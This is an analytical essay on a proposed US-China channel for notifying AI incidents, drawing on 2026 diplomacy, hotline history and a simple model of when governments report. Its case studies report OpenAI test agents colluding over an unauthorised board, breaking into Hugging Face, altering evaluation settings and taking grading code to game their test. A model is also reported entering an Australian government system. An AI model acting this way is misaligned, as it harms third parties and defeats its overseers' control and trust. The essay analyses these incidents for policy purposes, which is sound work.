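All these reports go to domestic authorities, who mostly keep them confidential. California's emergency office may forward them to the federal government, but none of the four sets of rules requires anyone to warn a rival state. A Chinese regulation from 2021 forbids companies and researchers from telling any foreign organisation about an undisclosed software flaw, except the maker of the product. So a warning between the United States and China has to come from a government, which can only pass on what its own companies have told it.

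### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. They discussed the risks of AI and how the world should govern it. The two governments had not held a second round by the time Donald Trump returned to office.

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, promised discussions, probably within four to eight weeks, on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by the Stanford forum DigiChina, introduced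 cautious comments from specialists by calling the promise of the new channels uncertain.

The next public step on incidents came four months later, on 20 September, when Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's report on the proposal, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry counted that round of trade talks as the first to include a dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

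On 25 September, the last day of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts together, which differ little except in the name of the technology. The White House promised the next round "by November" and Beijing "in November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions the channel in one sentence. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notice would contain.

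Huxiu's explanation for the agreement is an incident that CNN reported on 18 September. According to CNN, analysts at the US special operations command used an AI chatbot in the spring, during the war with Iran, to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter. The Manhattan talks opened two days after the story appeared, but neither government has connected the two events. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to talk about AI, so the story can at most have added urgency.

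Asked on 28 September whether the U.S.-China dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese spokesperson said that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that the United States opposed global rules that might stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Together, the two positions are compatible with a channel between the two governments, but probably not with one that the UN runs.

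Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary of the September agreement did not include the work on testing.

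When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump told NBC afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They agreed on nothing specific, but Trump was more open to guardrails than in September, when he agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add any.

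It is unconfirmed whether the promised November dialogue took place. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the governments had still not announced a date on 17 November. By contrast, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Board of Trade, which the leaders created in the same series of summits, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting. The official Chinese account of the summit, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November round, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue and Beijing had already counted a discussion inside trade talks as a first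 round.

The channel has even fewer visible results. Two days before the summit, neither government had announced who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what the receiving side should do after an alert. Until one of them confirms that a message has passed through it, the channel is best treated as an agreement in principle.

### A design for the channel

Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gave detailed provisional recommendations on these open questions from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, soon after the Beijing summit and before the September agreement. It defines an incident narrowly, as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual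 decline in a system's performance.

One proposal is for a channel between only the United States and China, on the grounds that they lead in AI and that more members would bring more political agendas. Civilian agencies would run it, and taking part would be voluntary. The proposal uses the word "notification" instead of "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like a regulator's demand. Messages would contain technical facts about shared dangers, such as stolen models, malfunctions, loss of control, attacks by non-state groups and accidental effects across borders. They would not contain accusations, intelligence or arguments about AI policy, and the two governments would deal with clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. The governments would also use the channel regularly between emergencies, so that it works in one.

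The State Department could lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests the leading companies' models before release. The department hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices on missiles with Moscow. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), the country's main AI regulator. The CAC is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and Karson and Koh recommend that it take part in its state role.

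1. The company tells CAISI what has happened.
2. CAISI's specialists judge how serious it is and write a factual notice.
3. The State Department sends the notice to the Chinese foreign ministry.
4. The ministry passes it to the CAC, whose own specialists assess it.
5. The CAC warns the Chinese companies and network operators at risk.

The message can stop at any of these steps. Karson and Koh concede that both countries' domestic reporting is underdeveloped, but they argue that AI is advancing too quickly for the governments to wait until it improves. They also see a risk that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral arrangements. They answer that neither side will bargain over the channel if both fear the same things. As evidence of shared fears, they cite Washington's tighter oversight after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a powerful model,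 and China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. These examples show that both governments worry about AI, but not that they worry about the same incidents, and a government may be more eager to hear about its rival's failures than to disclose its own.

### Calls that went unanswered

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. After both events, calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered, according to Karson and Koh. Calls on a later line between the two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice. China left that line unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

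Karson and Koh use this history to argue for civilian hosts, since political disputes may disrupt military channels more easily. The history only partly supports them. The older hotline, set up in 1998, connects the two countries' leaders, not their armed forces, so the silences of 1999 and 2001 were failures of a political channel. All four cases also involved a grievance against the other side. In China's view, it had been bombed or intruded upon, and it refused to talk in protest. The record is therefore better evidence for keeping hostile acts out of the channel than for choosing one ministry over another.

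Rivals have behaved differently when neither side was to blame. After the Kamchatka earthquake in July 2025, Russian and American scientists used and published each other's results during the war in Ukraine. The data were already being shared, so nobody had to decide to call the other side. Missile notices are an intermediate case. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the notices required by the last strategic arms treaty, but said it would keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

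These cases suggest that regular use helps, though they do not prove that it is enough. A weekly message is harder to interpret as a concession, and somebody has to decide to stop it. If nobody has used a hotline for a year, an angry government can show its displeasure simply by doing nothing. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' friendship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

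### Who finds out first

The older networks differ from the AI channel mainly in how much other states can see for themselves.

| Network | What prompts a message | Can rivals detect the event themselves? | Routine traffic | Hostile acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear test monitoring | Nothing: recordings flow continuously | Usually, above about 500 tons | Gigabytes a day | Included, but each state makes its own judgment |
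| Asteroid warning | A 1 percent chance of impact, for objects over about 10 metres | Yes | Daily observations | Do not arise |
| Disaster Charter | A request from an authorized user | Usually, by satellite | 85 activations in 2024 | Excluded |
| US-China AI channel | Not yet agreed | Often not | None announced | Not yet agreed; IAPS would exclude clear cases |

Why independent detection matters becomes clearer with a simple sum. Suppose that a government learns of an AI incident at home and is deciding whether to tell its rival. It will do so if

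h + qs > e + m

Here h is the help the government can expect for reporting, q is the chance that the rival will find out anyway, s is the extra damage if the government turns out to have hidden the incident, e is the exposure, and m is the blame for admitting it. Suppose h is 1, s is 6, and e and m are each 2. The government will then report the incident only if q is above one half. For an earthquake or a large explosion, q is close to 1 and silence achieves nothing. For a failure inside a laboratory, q might be 0.1, which makes the left side 1.6 and the right side 4, so the government does not report it.

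After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout and Sweden demanded an explanation. Within five months of the accident, governments had agreed on a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that may affect them. They could reasonably expect states to comply because other countries could detect fallout carried by the wind from an accident that a state had not reported.

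Some AI incidents are visible abroad. The victim of a cyberattack has records of the intrusion, and a stolen model may turn up online. But in the near-boarding of the Chinese cargo ship, China had no means of knowing that an AI error had put its sailors in danger, and the world found out only because people talked to CNN. The event would not have qualified under the IAPS design either, because it was a military matter and, since the troops never boarded, nothing required an urgent, large-scale response. If it belongs anywhere, it is in the talks on military crisis communication that the two governments also promised in September.

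The IAPS design addresses the other factors in a government's decision to report an incident. It keeps messages factual to reduce exposure and leaves out accusations to reduce blame. The help a government can expect from reporting can also be large. If an American system copied itself onto servers in China, the United States would need Chinese operators to shut the copies down. Raising the chance of discovery is a task for domestic policy, through reporting laws, outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers. A government has less reason to hide an incident from a rival if its own regulators and journalists will probably uncover it anyway.

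An agreed notification threshold would also help, because states would not have to decide during a crisis whether to report. The asteroid network can base its threshold on impact probability and size because astronomers everywhere measure both the same way, but AI incidents have no such scale. According to Huxiu, it is unsettled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and whether one side may set the threshold alone. Negotiators might do better to use facts that both sides can check, such as whether a system has acted on computers outside its developer's control, whether any of those computers are in the other country, and whether the developer can stop the system.

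Excluding hostile acts is much harder for AI than for floods. The Disaster Charter's members could turn down the request over the Kakhovka dam because a war was obviously under way there. A cyberattack by an AI system acting without orders looks at first like one that a government ordered, and the channel would be most valuable for preventing that confusion. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical accident as an attack. The channel would therefore have to accept ambiguous cases and exclude only those where both sides already know who is responsible. A government could abuse this by launching an attack and then reporting it as a malfunction, though the excuse would become less believable each time.

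### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents whose cybersecurity skills OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. According to the OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

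Each company could see only part of this. Hugging Face could find traces of intruders on its servers, but these would have looked much like any skilled attacker's. OpenAI had the messages its agents wrote to each other, which were needed to reconstruct the message board and the motive. So only OpenAI could establish that the intruders were its own agents and that no person had ordered the attack. METR's findings came out in August, some weeks after the event.

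A first shared notice in July could have been as sparse as the readings that the Soviet bloc exchanged in the 1980s. It could have stated that automated agents from a company's internal test had entered a named platform without permission, that no person or government had directed them, when this began, and whether the company had stopped them. It could also have listed the network addresses the agents used and advised the platform's users to replace their access keys and check files for changes. It could have left out the flaws the agents exploited until Hugging Face had repaired them.

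Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face, so the advice about keys and files would have been directly useful to them. Other laboratories in either country that run large teams of agents could have checked whether their agents had found a way to communicate. A Chinese security agency that noticed the intrusion would have learned that it was not watching an American intelligence operation. Hugging Face itself needed notice from OpenAI, which did not require a government channel.

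The notice would also have told China that several hundred of OpenAI's agents could cooperate in an attack on a professional technology company, and that OpenAI's containment had failed. That information is valuable to intelligence services and competitors. But METR published most of it within weeks, so the notice would mainly have let China learn it sooner. Blame is the greater deterrent to sending a notice. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers read any notice first. American aviation eased a similar problem in the 1970s by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties.

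Existing rules fit the case badly. Because nobody was hurt, the break-in would count under California's law only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. By Sam McCandlish's account, the law's limit of 10²⁶ operations would also exclude it. The European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it applies to models on the European market, which may not include one still being tested. Even the IAPS definition might not cover the break-in, because repairing one platform is hardly an urgent, large-scale response. In that case, news of one of the year's best-known AI incidents would have had to travel in the channel's routine traffic.

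A less famous case may better illustrate what the channel is for. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Australia is an American ally and could accept the explanation. If the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's system instead, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect espionage, and a prompt notice from Washington would have been very useful to both governments.

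### Warnings, fixes and shared tests

These cases give some idea of what the channel could contribute to the participation condition. Warnings would be the easiest benefit to withhold from a state that left, because a bilateral channel delivers them to only one other government. Once a company publishes a fix for its software, though, anyone can install it, so a state that left would lose only the head start. Tsunami centres gain up to three minutes from the test ban network's data, while a warning about a software flaw might arrive days before the public fix, which is enough time for an operator to disconnect a vulnerable system.

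Shared testing methods, which Bessent put on the American agenda, could help both countries' laboratories before anything goes wrong. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. A test of whether a model obeys an order to shut down reveals little, but a test of whether it can break into a power station contains a list of ways to do so, which a rival could use to train a more dangerous model. Sharing tests also gives a state little reason to stay in the arrangement, since a state that leaves keeps the tests it has already received.

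A cautious government would limit what it sends because the receiver could misuse it. A notice that describes a flaw too early could help the receiver attack unrepaired systems, and China's rule against passing undisclosed flaws abroad shows that Beijing already recognizes this risk. The sender can manage the risk by withholding technical details until a repair exists, but the warning is then less useful to the defenders who need it most.

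Quarrels over blame have not stopped the talks so far. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. China responded to the charge and went ahead with the dialogue, according to Huxiu. The tighter American chip rules in November did not stop the Shenzhen summit either. Both governments seem able to keep AI safety separate from AI competition, at least while their leaders want good relations. They have not yet had to do so after an incident that harmed one of them.

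The channel is most likely to fail because the governments send nothing. They have little reason to leave, since taking part requires almost no effort and each chooses what to disclose, but they also have little reason to report anything. When Russian stations stopped sending data in 2019, the CTBTO could publish which ones had stopped because it expected a constant supply. If a channel carries only emergency reports, nobody can tell a year without incidents from a year in which both governments failed to report them.

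Routine traffic would show whether the channel was working. The two governments could exchange a summary of lesser incidents every month, run a practice alert every quarter, and publish the number of messages exchanged but not their contents. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company and one of its models entered a foreign government's system. A count of zero for such a year would show that the channel was not working.
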